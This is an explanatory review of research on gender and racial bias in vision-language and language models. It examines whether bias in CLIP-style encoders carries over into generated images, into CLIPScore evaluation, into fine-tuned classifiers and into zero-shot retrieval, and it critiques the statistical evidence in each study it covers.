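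None of these correlations measures downstream bias. VTAB+ tests whether a model can recognise an object or detect eye disease in a scan, and its accuracy score doesn't show whether the mistakes affect one group more than another. A model could have a high association score and excellent accuracy, yet retrieve equal numbers of men and women for "engineer". To find out whether association scores predict skewed search results, researchers would have to measure the share of men and women in each model's results and compare it with the model's association score.

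## How a biased text encoder affects images and their evaluation

A text-to-image generator receives a prompt only as embeddings, so a bias in the text encoder could carry over into the images. If the embedding of "nurse" is very close to that of "woman nurse", for example, the generator will produce nearly the same images for both prompts, as Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) proved in *Bias Begets Bias*.

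### The theorem

The theorem compares sets of images by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any kind of image. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance between the images for "nurse" and those for "woman nurse" is 0.05, the share of women can differ by at most five percentage points between the two prompts.

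The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the generator responds smoothly to the prompt. Moving the prompt's embedding by a distance d changes the network's score (the direction in which it moves a noisy image) by at most L × d, for any image and noise level. The constant L is large if the generator reacts strongly to small changes in the embedding. The second is that the images for "woman nurse" and "man nurse" barely overlap, so the total variation distance between their distributions is at least 1 − ε, where ε is small.

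Now let d be the distance between the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse", and let T be the length of the denoising process. If

d ≤ ε / (L√T)

then the images for "nurse" are within ε of those for "woman nurse", and at least 1 − 2ε away from those for "man nurse". With ε = 0.05, and a generator that always draws a woman for "woman nurse", at least 95% of the images for "nurse" will show women.

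The proof adds up the squared difference between the two prompts' scores over the whole denoising process. The scores differ by at most L × d at any moment, so the total is at most T × L² × d². By Girsanov's theorem, this total limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily the two sets of finished images can be told apart. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and that square root is below ε here. The claim about "man nurse" follows because the images for "nurse" can't be close to both of two sets of images that barely overlap.

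### How close is close enough?

Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness condition "extremely strong". We can see how strong it is without knowing L or T, because the smoothness assumption also applies to "woman nurse" and "man nurse". These prompts give almost entirely different images, so their embeddings must be far apart. Together, the two conditions require these embeddings to be at least √2(1 − ε)/ε times as far from each other as "nurse" is from "woman nurse". For ε = 0.05, that is about 27 times.

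Real embeddings come nowhere near this. In CLIP, Kuchlous and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.973 between "nurse" and "female nurse" and 0.951 between "nurse" and "male nurse". For embeddings of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of 0.23 and 0.31. The two gendered prompts can therefore be at most 0.55 apart, which is less than 2.4 times 0.23. Even the largest ε that the theorem allows for two groups, just under 0.25, would require a factor of more than 4. The theorem therefore can't apply to nurses in CLIP, however smooth the generator is. (This check is rough for Stable Diffusion, which gives the generator one embedding per token instead of a single one for the prompt.)

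The theorem also doesn't show how milder biases affect the images. Smoothness limits how fast the images can change as the embedding moves, but not which images appear along the way. If "nurse" lay halfway between "woman nurse" and "man nurse", a generator could still draw 10% women or 90%. A perfectly fitted generator would draw women in proportion to their share of the training images captioned "nurse", regardless of the distances, as long as the encoder gave that caption its own embedding. So when the embeddings are slightly skewed, the images may be heavily skewed or not skewed at all.

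Kuchlous and colleagues describe an unbiased embedding space as a necessary condition for balanced images, but they prove only that balance is impossible if one group's embedding is extremely close to the neutral one.

*LightFair* (2025) goes further and claims that, under extra assumptions, equal distances are equivalent to balanced output. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's text encoder so that each occupation lay about equally far from images of men and images of women. On their measure of gender imbalance, where zero means an even split, version 1.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.30 and version 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.33. These are large improvements, but the output was still far from balanced. Some of the remaining skew may come from the original encoder, which the method still uses for roughly the first quarter of denoising to protect image quality.

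### Correlation between embeddings and images

The fine-tuning result shows that changing the encoder can change the images, but not that the encoder caused the original skew. Adding "female" to a prompt would also change the images, whatever had made them mostly male.

Several studies have looked for a link between biased text embeddings and biased outputs in unmodified models. *LightFair* compared 80 occupations, with 500 images of each, and found that those with more lopsided embeddings also had more lopsided images. Kuchlous and colleagues found only a mild correlation across 146 professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used a version of CLIP to label the images, so CLIP's stereotypes may have affected both the embedding and image measurements. *FAIRT2V* (2026) reports a similar correlation for 16 occupations in generated videos and concludes that the text encoder is the primary source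 of the bias.

A correlation is not enough to support that conclusion. Encoders and generators both learn from captioned images on the web, so they could pick up the same stereotypes independently. Newer generators may also use more than one encoder. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) explains that FLUX.1-dev combines CLIP with a language model called T5. A skew in CLIP's embeddings is therefore only part of what reaches the image generator.

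*LightFair* also claims that the denoising network enlarges the encoder's bias. For six occupations, the gap between the male and female distances was larger for embeddings of the generated images than for embeddings of the prompts. But the image embeddings may be more spread out than the text embeddings, which would make every gap larger.

### A biased encoder with balanced images

Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch on gender-balanced images to separate the encoder's effect from that of the training images. They used Stable Diffusion to make 12,000 training images each of nurses, philosophers and people in general, half of them men and half women. All the people were white with black hair, and everyone in a category wore the same kind of clothes.

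For the prompts, they used word embeddings trained on news text, which had a known gender bias. "Nurse" was closer to "woman" (cosine similarity 0.441) than to "man" (0.255). "Philosopher" was closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176), and "person" was nearly neutral. Each training image appeared with several single-word labels, so a picture of a male nurse taught the model about "man", "nurse" and "person". Half of the pictures labelled "nurse" showed men, so a model that fit the data perfectly would have produced women in 50% of its images for "nurse".

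The model generated 170 images for each word, though a table in the paper says 200. The images were only 64 pixels wide and some didn't contain a recognisable person, so two reviewers discarded the unclear ones and agreed on a label for the rest.

| Prompt | Women in training images | Usable generated images | Women in generated images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 50% | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 50% | 139 | 50.4% |
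| Philosopher | 50% | 130 | 44.6% |

Both occupations moved in the direction of their embeddings, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 69% for nurses and 36% to 54% for philosophers, so neither result alone clearly differs from an even split. The 15-point gap between them is better evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

The discarded images are also a problem. The usable images of nurses showed 65 women and 44 men, so the total would have been even if the 61 discarded images had contained 21 more men than women. The experiment also used only one trained model. A second model, trained with the embeddings of "man" and "woman" swapped, would have been a good control, because the skew should have reversed if the embeddings caused it.

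If the effect is real, it probably comes from imperfect learning. The generator treats similar embeddings similarly, so what it learns from pictures labelled "woman" affects what it draws for "nurse". A larger and better-trained generator might distinguish the two words better, which could reduce the skew.

The model's training images had no skew, but its output was skewed by almost ten points. That skew was already present in the news text used to train the word embeddings. A generator with a pretrained encoder has two sets of training data, but amplification is usually measured against only the images. When Stable Diffusion's output is more skewed than the images in LAION-5B, some of the difference may come from the private data that OpenAI used to train CLIP. That part would look like amplification by the generator, even though it was transferred from the encoder.

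### An early audit of Stable Diffusion's components

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues tried to trace gender bias through Stable Diffusion 1.5 by testing the dataset, CLIP and the output separately. They first posted the work as *Fair Diffusion* (2023), then published it as *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (2024).

They used CLIP to search LAION-5B for images that matched "A photo of the face of a" followed by an occupation, which gave 1.83 million images for about 150 occupations. They then generated 250 images per occupation with the same prompt and used the same classifier to label gender in both sets. The generated images were more skewed than the LAION-5B images for 56% of occupations, less skewed for 22%, and within four percentage points of them for the remaining 22%.

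Those proportions are uncertain because, with 250 images, chance alone can move a share near 50% by about six points, which is more than the four-point margin. The search may also have distorted the baseline. If CLIP matches "nurse" more readily with women, a search with a fixed cut-off will return too many female nurses, which would make the dataset look more skewed than it is and hide some amplification. Friedrich and colleagues chose a low cut-off to reduce this risk. Their comparison also doesn't correct for captions that mention gender, and Seshadri's team found that such captions explain much of the gap.

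In the image association test of CLIP, pictures of men were closer than pictures of women to images of science, as opposed to art, with an effect size of 0.63. The effect sizes were 0.57 for engineering against caregiving and 0.58 for career against family. The test measured CLIP's image embeddings, but Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. The result is still relevant because CLIP's two encoders are trained to match each other, but it doesn't directly measure the bias that enters the generator.

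The effect sizes rose to between 0.99 and 1.57 when the team compared white men with Black women, and they concluded that ethnicity amplifies the gender bias. But that comparison used only three images per group. Six images can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and the test could hardly have given strong evidence.

The audit found bias in all three places but could not determine how much each contributed. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to attribute the shift to a single component.

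### Recognising people and drawing them

Some newer systems use one model both to answer questions about images and to generate them. In *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven such models were equally fair at both tasks.

In the understanding test, each model received images of people in 52 occupations, most of them AI-generated and the rest real photographs, and had to name the occupation. The score falls if accuracy, or the tendency to give a particular answer, differs by gender, age or skin tone. In the generation test, each model generated 160 images per occupation from a prompt that named only the job, and the score falls as gender, age and skin-tone groups become less equally represented. The last column of the table below converts the benchmark's gender measure into the average share of images that show an occupation's majority gender.

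| Model | Understanding score | Generation score | Images showing the majority gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmon | 74.4 | 50.0 | 95% |
| Bagel | 71.5 | 82.6 | 87% |
| Show-o | 68.3 | 70.0 | 90% |
| BLIP3-o | 62.1 | 35.3 | 99% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 90% |
| VILA-U | 39.9 | 59.9 | 97% |
| Janus-Pro | 32.8 | 56.8 | 94% |

The two scores use different scales, so we can compare only the rankings, which barely agree. Their rank correlation is 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. Harmon came first in understanding and second to last in generation. With only seven models, we can't rule out a moderate correlation, but a good score on one task doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

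This can happen because one task is to identify a person's job, while the other is to draw a person who has a given job. A model could recognise every male nurse by his uniform and still draw only women when asked for a nurse.

Zhao and colleagues also examined BLIP3-o, where a language model processes the prompt and a projection layer converts the result into input for a diffusion model. In the text encoder, "doctor" was closer to female words (an average similarity of 0.093) than to male ones (0.051). "Electrician" and "painter" were also slightly closer to female words. But in whole prompts, "a doctor" was 6.5% further from "a female doctor" than from "a male doctor" before the projection layer, and 49% further after it. The layer widened the gap in the same direction for all ten occupations tested.

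Two measures of the same model indicate opposite genders for doctors. Zhao's team treat the male doctor as the stereotype, and nearly all of BLIP3-o's images for a typical occupation show one gender. If most of the doctors it generates are men, the comparison of whole prompts predicts the majority correctly and the word-level score does not.

The paper reports the word-level differences as absolute values, which hides this disagreement. It also calls the encoder relatively unbiased because the differences are small, averaging about 0.05. But the similarities are small too. The difference for "machinist" is 0.11, which is larger than any of the similarities used to calculate these differences.

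In Harmon, the skew seems to grow later. Its decoder builds an image step by step, and gender bias, as measured by a probe, increased rapidly during the first ten steps. Neither analysis proves where the final skew came from, because the team measured the internal representations without changing them. A stronger test would be to correct BLIP3-o's projection layer and count the men and women in the new images.

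### How CLIPScore can reward a skewed generator

Embeddings also affect how researchers judge generators. CLIPScore measures how well an image fits a prompt by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, and researchers average it over many images to compare models. If CLIP associates doctors with men, a picture of a male doctor may score higher than an equally good picture of a female one.

Kuchlous and colleagues collected pictures of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images, then compared the whole set with each of the two prompts. For "doctor", the men's pictures scored 0.02 higher than the women's. For "nurse", the same men's pictures scored 0.061 lower. A difference in photo quality between the genders can't explain this reversal, but clothing might if the men wore white coats more often.

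A generator's average score is a weighted average of the scores for its men and women. If m is the share of men, it is

m × (men's score) + (1 − m) × (women's score)

This average is linear in m, so unless the two scores are equal, a generator gets the highest average by drawing only one gender.

| Prompt | Only men | Half men, half women | Only women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.780 |
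| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.803 | 0.833 |

A generator that drew only male doctors would score about 1% higher than a balanced one, and one that drew only female nurses about 4% higher. The paper says the advantage would be over 5%, but its own figures don't support this. An advantage of 1% to 4% could still change which of two models of similar quality ranks higher.

The paper proposes a fairness condition that would prevent this. If a scorer's average error is at most α for images of men and for images of women, and both groups fit the prompt equally well, then changing the share of men can't change a generator's average score by more than 2α. The gap of 0.061 for nurses means that CLIPScore's average error is at least 0.03 for one of the groups.

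Checking this condition requires human ratings of how well each image fits, so Kuchlous and colleagues also look for a test that uses only text. They prove that a fair scorer must place "male nurse" and "female nurse" about equally close to "nurse". But the proof assumes that image embeddings lie very near the embeddings of matching prompts, and a similarity of around 0.8 is too low for the result to establish much about CLIP. In practice, the text gaps had the same direction as the image gaps, but their relative sizes differed. The gap for nurses was about one and a half times the gap for doctors when measured with text, and three times the gap for doctors when measured with images.

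### Correcting the score

The proposed correction, subclass-score, compares each image with versions of the prompt that name a group and keeps the highest score. For "doctor", an image would receive the higher of its scores for "male doctor" and "female doctor". This prevents a picture of a woman from scoring lower just because CLIP's embedding of "doctor" is biased toward men.

In tests with the same pictures, the corrected score for both "doctor" and "nurse" stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. The team also tried averaging the image embeddings before comparing them with the prompt, which should reward a mixture of people, but this was about as biased as the ordinary method.

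The correction requires someone to choose the groups, and CLIP may still match men to "male doctor" better than it matches women to "female doctor". Even a perfect correction would give an all-male set of doctors the same score as a balanced one. That is appropriate for a measure of how well images fit a prompt, but researchers would still have to count the men and women separately.

Other scorers have the same problem as CLIPScore. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP and newer scorers, including some trained on human preferences, on sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. When the prompt named an occupation, the scores correlated with women's share of its workforce. VQAScore, which is computed by asking a model whether the image shows what the prompt describes, ranked images of white people above images of Black people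 for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

The team also used the scores to improve images, repeatedly adjusting the starting noise to raise the score without changing the generator or the prompt. When the original pictures showed women and the prompts left gender open, optimising CLIP's score turned more than 26% of the pictures into ones that a classifier labelled as men. Optimising the score from ImageReward, which was trained on human preferences, did so for more than 39%. Some of these changes might have happened with any scorer, because new noise can return the generator to the gender it usually produces. The tests on matched images don't have this weakness, since they involve no generation.

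Developers use the same scores to filter training images, fine-tune generators and choose which of several outputs to show. CLIP's association between women and nursing can therefore influence a generator that doesn't use CLIP as its text encoder.

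## Whether bias scores survive fine-tuning

Developers who want to filter comments or sort job applications usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of their task rather than train one from scratch. The bias transfer hypothesis is that social biases in the pretrained model carry over into the fine-tuned system and cause harm there. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named and tested this hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*.

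If bias in a pretrained model carries over through fine-tuning, a company could remove the stereotypes from one model and make every system built on it fairer. Otherwise, developers have to test each system, because the original model's good score on an association test is weak evidence that those systems are fair. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could erase a bias, but the fine-tuning examples could also teach the model the same bias again.

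### Changing the bias before training the task

The most direct test is to change a model's bias score, train the model on a task and see whether its bias on that task changes too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, did this with hundreds of models that used word embeddings.

The researchers made the embeddings more or less biased in two ways. They removed up to 5% of the training text so that pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" appeared together more or less often, or they moved the embeddings of such words closer together or further apart after training. They then measured bias with the WEAT and used the embeddings in coreference systems, which work out which person a pronoun refers to, and in hate speech detectors, which classified English and Spanish tweets. They measured bias in each task as the difference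 between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) or recall (the share of true cases it finds).

In coreference resolution, the WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with task bias for word2vec embeddings but no significant correlation for fastText, which builds a word's embedding partly from parts of the word. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when the team edited finished embeddings and negative when they changed the training text. The team found no positive correlation for gender bias in Spanish in any setting.

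Even when the embeddings were not modified, the choice of embedding method could reverse the bias. English detectors that used fastText had 10 points higher precision for hate speech against men than against women, while those that used word2vec had 4 points lower precision for hate speech against men than against women.

These results are good evidence against using the WEAT as a general predictor, but weaker evidence that no relationship exists, because small changes to the training text may have produced too narrow a range of scores to reveal one. The experiment also didn't test fine-tuning, because the team froze the embeddings and trained only the network that used them.

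Steed's team fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and the other was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For occupations, their intrinsic measure compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". This measure is intrinsic only in the wider sense that includes token probabilities. The extrinsic measure was the proportion of women's biographies that the classifier labelled correctly, divided by the same proportion for men's.

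Before fine-tuning, the team debiased the word embeddings by changing each word's component along the directions that carry gender. If that component is c, the new one is

(1 − γ)c

At the standard setting, γ = 1, the component disappears. At γ = 50, it changes from c to −49c, a large overcorrection. The intrinsic score fell as intended, but the fine-tuned classifiers' behaviour barely changed. At every setting, they were about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Bias across occupations at γ = 50 had a correlation of 0.96 with bias without debiasing.

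This method changed only the word embeddings, so RoBERTa's later layers could have preserved the bias. But the team also trained a version from random weights, without pretraining. It was less accurate (80.4% instead of 86.3%), but its pattern of bias across occupations still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original's. The classifier evidently could learn most of that pattern from the biographies alone.

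### Two sources of the same bias

Before any intervention, occupations with a larger bias in RoBERTa also tended to have a larger bias in the fine-tuned classifier, with a correlation of 0.43. For the groups mentioned in Wikipedia comments, the correlation was 0.59. Steed and colleagues suggest that the pretraining and fine-tuning data contain the same cultural patterns, so the two biases could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

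The regression supports this explanation. A reduction of 0.3 in the pronoun score, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio of correct classifications. A 10% increase in the share of women's biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% change. The pretrained model mattered more for toxicity classification than for occupation classification. A one-standard-deviation increase in its negative associations with a group was associated with a 3.7% rise in false positives, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data.

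However, balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation barely changed the results, and the pattern of bias still correlated at 0.94 with the original. So the share of women predicts the bias well but can't be its main cause. Men's and women's biographies may also differ in wording, which balancing their numbers doesn't change.

The comments gave a clearer test, because the team could delete every comment that mentioned any of the 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The table shows how closely the pattern of false positives across these terms matched the original pattern after this deletion.

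| | All comments kept | Comments with identity terms deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained RoBERTa | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| No pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when the team removed both sources of bias. A pretrained RoBERTa classified the single word "gay" as toxic even if no fine-tuning comment had contained it. Without pretraining, a few comments containing the word were enough to teach the model the same bias.

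This result changes what we can conclude from the failed debiasing. If either source is sufficient, removing one will have little effect, but that doesn't mean the source is harmless. Steed's team conclude that the fine-tuning data matter much more than the pretrained model, which fits their results for typical datasets. Their deletion experiment shows that the pretrained model's biases can take over where the fine-tuning data provide no evidence. (The version without pretraining was only 67.4% accurate on comments, compared with 94.3% for the original, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

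Some biases in summarisation models also persist through fine-tuning. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied associations between names and nationalities. A biased summary might call a scientist Korean because of her name when the article doesn't give her nationality. Ladhak and colleagues found that changes to the fine-tuning data and method could affect how often such invented facts appeared, but not which biases they reflected.

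That is evidence for transfer, and it is compatible with the results on biographies. Hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies contain a lot of information about gender and occupation, so a classifier can learn new associations from them during fine-tuning. Examples of good summaries may contain much less information about which names belong to which nationality, which would leave the pretrained associations in place.

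### Comparing existing models

Researchers can also compare models that already differ in bias. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) did this with 19 models from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They calculated two intrinsic scores for each group, one from embeddings and one from token probabilities. They also fine-tuned each model on two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of hate speech, and measured false positives for each group. A model's bias on each measure was the variance of its scores across groups.

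Comparing two intrinsic scores with bias on two classification tasks, for three kinds of group (gender, race and religion), gave 12 correlations. Eleven were between −0.38 and 0.28. The other, between the token-probability score for race and false positives in hate speech detection, was 0.73. That is too high to dismiss as chance, but the same score had a correlation of −0.37 with racial bias on the toxic comments.

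With only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.45 to 0.45, so most of these results are consistent with a moderate relationship. When Cao's team replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in the association test with toxic and non-toxic ones, the average correlation between the embedding score and the fine-tuned classifiers' bias rose from 0.03 to 0.27.

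In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) compared several intrinsic measures with the bias of five models fine-tuned on the same kind of biographies that Steed's team used. A version of the WEAT that uses the target word's embedding within a sentence correlated strongly with bias in the task, while CrowS-Pairs, the test based on pairs of sentences, correlated less.

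Most of the correlations were negative, which Delobelle and colleagues say is expected because a higher score on the biography task means more bias. But a higher WEAT score also means more bias, so a negative correlation would normally mean that models with stronger stereotypes made fairer predictions. Five models are too few to choose a measure by, because a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant.

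### When mitigation carries over

Some bias corrections survive fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias, discarded the final classification layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second task with no further correction.

For hate speech, the correction discouraged the model from relying on words such as "Muslim" or "black". Let φ be the amount by which the model's prediction changes when one of these words is removed from a text. Training minimised

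ordinary loss + α × (sum of φ² over the identity words in the text)

where α sets the strength of the correction. The model could still learn to recognise hate speech, but it paid a penalty if the mere mention of a group affected its answer.

The team then tested the final classifiers on about 77,000 artificial sentences that mentioned various groups. The table gives the sum of the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is fairer. The datasets come from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

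| First task → final task | Final task only | First task without correction | First task with correction | Correction in the final task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gab → other half of Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The correction clearly carried over when both tasks used data from Gab. When the tasks used different datasets, most of the improvement came from training on an additional hate speech dataset. For example, training on Stormfront before Gab lowered the score by 6.0 without the correction. Adding the correction lowered it by only another 1.8, which is less than the margin of 3.3 that the paper reports for the corrected model. Correcting the final task directly worked much better in all three cases.

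The evidence was stronger for dialect. Jin's team tested a toxicity classifier on tweets in African American English and treated them all as harmless, since few tweets are toxic. The classifier correctly labeled 78.8% of them as harmless when it had no earlier training task, 79.0% after an ordinary first task and 81.2% after a first task with bias correction. Correcting bias directly in the final task made the result slightly worse in this test.

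For coreference, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with no earlier task. It rose to 10.5 points when the model was first trained on occupations, and to 9.3 when that training included a bias correction. The correction removed about half of the added bias, but the gap was still smaller without the occupation task. Attempts to reduce several biases at once also had mixed results. One combination of three corrections produced a usable coreference model in only one of six runs.

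Freezing the corrected weights to preserve the correction increased bias in two of the three cases tested. On harmless news sentences that mentioned a group, the Stormfront classifier's accuracy was 81.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 64.6% with frozen weights. Jin and colleagues suggest that a classifier with frozen weights is less flexible and relies more on simple but misleading clues. So fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a correction, and results from frozen embeddings may not apply to fine-tuned systems.

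Jin's team changed how the model performed a related task, while Steed's team removed associations from its word embeddings. This difference could explain why Jin's correction partly survived fine-tuning and Steed's had almost no effect. Jin's team didn't measure intrinsic bias, so their results can't show that a lower association score predicts a fairer system.

### Decisions by large language models

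In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) found that reducing stereotypes in large language models can make decisions slightly fairer after fine-tuning. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini.

They asked each model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then trained the models to minimise

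−λ₁ × (loss on the stereotypical answer) + λ₂ × (loss on the other answer) + λ₃ × (difference between the two probabilities)² + λ₄ × (change from the original model)

The first two terms make the stereotypical answer less likely and the other one more likely. The third stops the model from overshooting. Without it, Gemma went from choosing the stereotypical answer with a probability of 81% to choosing the opposite one almost every time. The fourth limits changes to the model's answers on unrelated questions.

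The team next converted records about real people into text, with phrases such as "sex is Male", and fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income above $50,000 or credit risk, without further bias correction. The table shows the probability gap on new questions of the first kind, then the difference between the shares of men and women who received a positive prediction. Both are in percentage points and are given before and after the stereotype training.

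| Model | Gap between "women" and "men" | Employment | Income | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 56.0 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma | 61.4 → 9.2 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi | 41.8 → 2.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The intrinsic gap fell by 85% to 93%. In the employment and income tasks, the difference in positive predictions fell in all six cases, but the average fell by only about 4%, from 18.9 points to 18.2. The changes in the credit task were larger and less consistent. The credit dataset has only 1,000 people, and the fine-tuned models were 64% to 68% accurate, compared with 74% for a simple logistic regression.

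Arzaghi's team also measured differences in accuracy and in error rates. Across all three measures, 23 of 27 comparisons improved. The paper says in one place that the improvements were significant on every measure, but the p-value for the accuracy gap was 0.089, which a later passage correctly calls non-significant. The other two measures each improved in eight of nine cases (p = 0.019). The test treats the nine cases as independent, but they come from only three models and three datasets, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

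In a second setup, the team froze the language models and trained a logistic regression on their embeddings. Here, stereotype training reduced the average accuracy gap for employment from 15.3 points to 10.1, compared with a reduction from 10.6 to 10.4 in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning alone had already brought the gap close to 10.1 points, which left less for stereotype training to improve.

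The team also combined stereotype training with a correction to the task data that adds a copy of each record with the gender changed. They report stronger statistical evidence for the combination than for stereotype training alone. But the published p-values for the combination match a count of all 18 cases, frozen and fine-tuned, while those for stereotype training match a count of only the nine fine-tuned cases. Across those nine, both approaches reduced the difference in positive predictions in eight cases and the difference in error rates in eight cases.

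The choice of baseline also matters. In the employment dataset, 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs, a gap of ten points. The fine-tuned models already showed a smaller gap than this before the stereotype training, and that training moved them further from the data.

Arzaghi and colleagues' design differs from the older experiments in ways that could make transfer easier to detect. They retrained all of each model's weights to remove stereotypes, while Steed's debiasing method edited only the word embeddings. Their stereotype questions were about money and work, as were the decisions. Their records also stated each person's sex, whereas Steed's team had removed the pronouns from the biographies. A correction that weakens associations with "women" and "men" could more plausibly affect a decision when the input contains similar words.

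We still can't tell whether the decisions became fairer because the stereotypes weakened, since the extra training might have changed the decisions anyway. Goldfarb-Tarrant's approach of increasing bias as well as reducing it would help test this. Arzaghi's team already have a version of Gemma with reversed stereotypes, but they didn't test its decisions. If the stereotypes affect decisions after fine-tuning, the reversed version should shift decisions further in women's favour than the balanced one.

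## Whether bias scores predict behaviour when a model is only prompted

Many developers never fine-tune a model. Instead, they prompt it by writing instructions and perhaps adding a few worked examples, which makes it few-shot prompting. In zero-shot use, the model gets no examples of the task. For instance, an image search engine can use CLIP zero-shot by embedding the user's words and returning the pictures with the nearest embeddings.

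When a model is only prompted, bias scores sometimes predict its behaviour better than they do after fine-tuning. We might expect this because prompting leaves the weights fixed, so no new dataset can remove a bias or reintroduce it, as the biographies did in Steed's experiments. But the published correlations range from almost 0 to 0.99, and much of that variation seems to come from differences in what the studies compared.

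### Searching with the same embeddings

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested zero-shot search in two sizes of CLIP and in BLIP-2, another model that matches images with text. They studied how pleasant or unpleasant each model's associations with Asian, Black and white men and women were. They used 1,000 face images for each of the six groups, each made by blending two photographs of real people. For the text, they used about 20,000 words that people had rated for pleasantness, and put each word in a plain sentence such as "This is the word happy".

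The team first gave each face an association score, using the formula that Caliskan's team applied to single words but comparing each face with the 25 most pleasant and the 25 least pleasant sentences. Next, the model retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the face, and the team averaged the human ratings of the words in them. They then calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the average ratings across the 1,000 faces in a group.

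They also ran the search from text to images, and tested whether a word's association with a group predicted how many of that group's faces it retrieved. The average correlation over 114 analyses was 0.83. Forty-two of the analyses were baselines that don't measure bias, such as whether a picture of a Black woman retrieves phrases about Black women. Going by the published averages, the other 72 have a mean of about 0.82, so the baselines barely changed the average.

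The correlations varied between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved pleasant or unpleasant photographs for phrases naming a group, the correlation was 0.86 for white women but only 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. Ghate's team suggest that phrases like "Asian men" are rare in the training data, so the model represents them less consistently. But they also use rarity to explain a low correlation for white women (0.53) in one of the baselines. If the phrase "white women" is too rare for the model to represent well, the correlation of 0.86 is hard to explain.

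These correlations compare faces within one group. A high value for Black women means that the faces with the most unpleasant scores retrieved more unpleasant words than other Black women's faces. It doesn't show whether Black women's faces as a group retrieved more unpleasant words than white women's faces, which is what most people would mean by bias in a search engine.

### Is the correlation built in?

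One objection to this experiment is that the search ranks items by cosine similarity and the association score is also calculated from cosine similarities, so the two were almost certain to agree.

We can see how far this is true by scaling all the embeddings to length 1. Let f be a face, p the average of the 25 pleasant sentences and u the average of the 25 unpleasant ones. The top line of the score is then

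f · p − f · u = f · (p − u)

and the search ranks each sentence x by f · x. If we shift the face a small distance t in the direction p − u, its score rises, and its dot product with x changes by t × (p − u) · x. This change is largest for sentences that resemble the pleasant ones more than the unpleasant ones, so those sentences move up the ranking. A face with a higher score will therefore tend to retrieve more pleasant words, as long as pleasantness has roughly the same direction for the other words as for the 50 in the score. Those 50 sentences are also among the ones the search can return, although they can fill at most a tenth of the 500 places.

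Ghate and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the relationship "is not trivial", because the correlations differ so much between groups. This variation shows that the score and the search are different calculations, but it doesn't show that the score predicts anything beyond similarity, since two imperfect summaries of the same similarities would also agree better for some groups than for others. The correlations were about as high (0.84 and 0.87) in the baselines that used general photographs instead of faces. The experiment may mostly show that 50 words are enough to represent pleasantness in these models.

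That is still useful to someone running an image search engine, because the engine itself ranks images by similarity. It is less informative about image generators that use CLIP's text encoder, which Ghate's team leave to future work.

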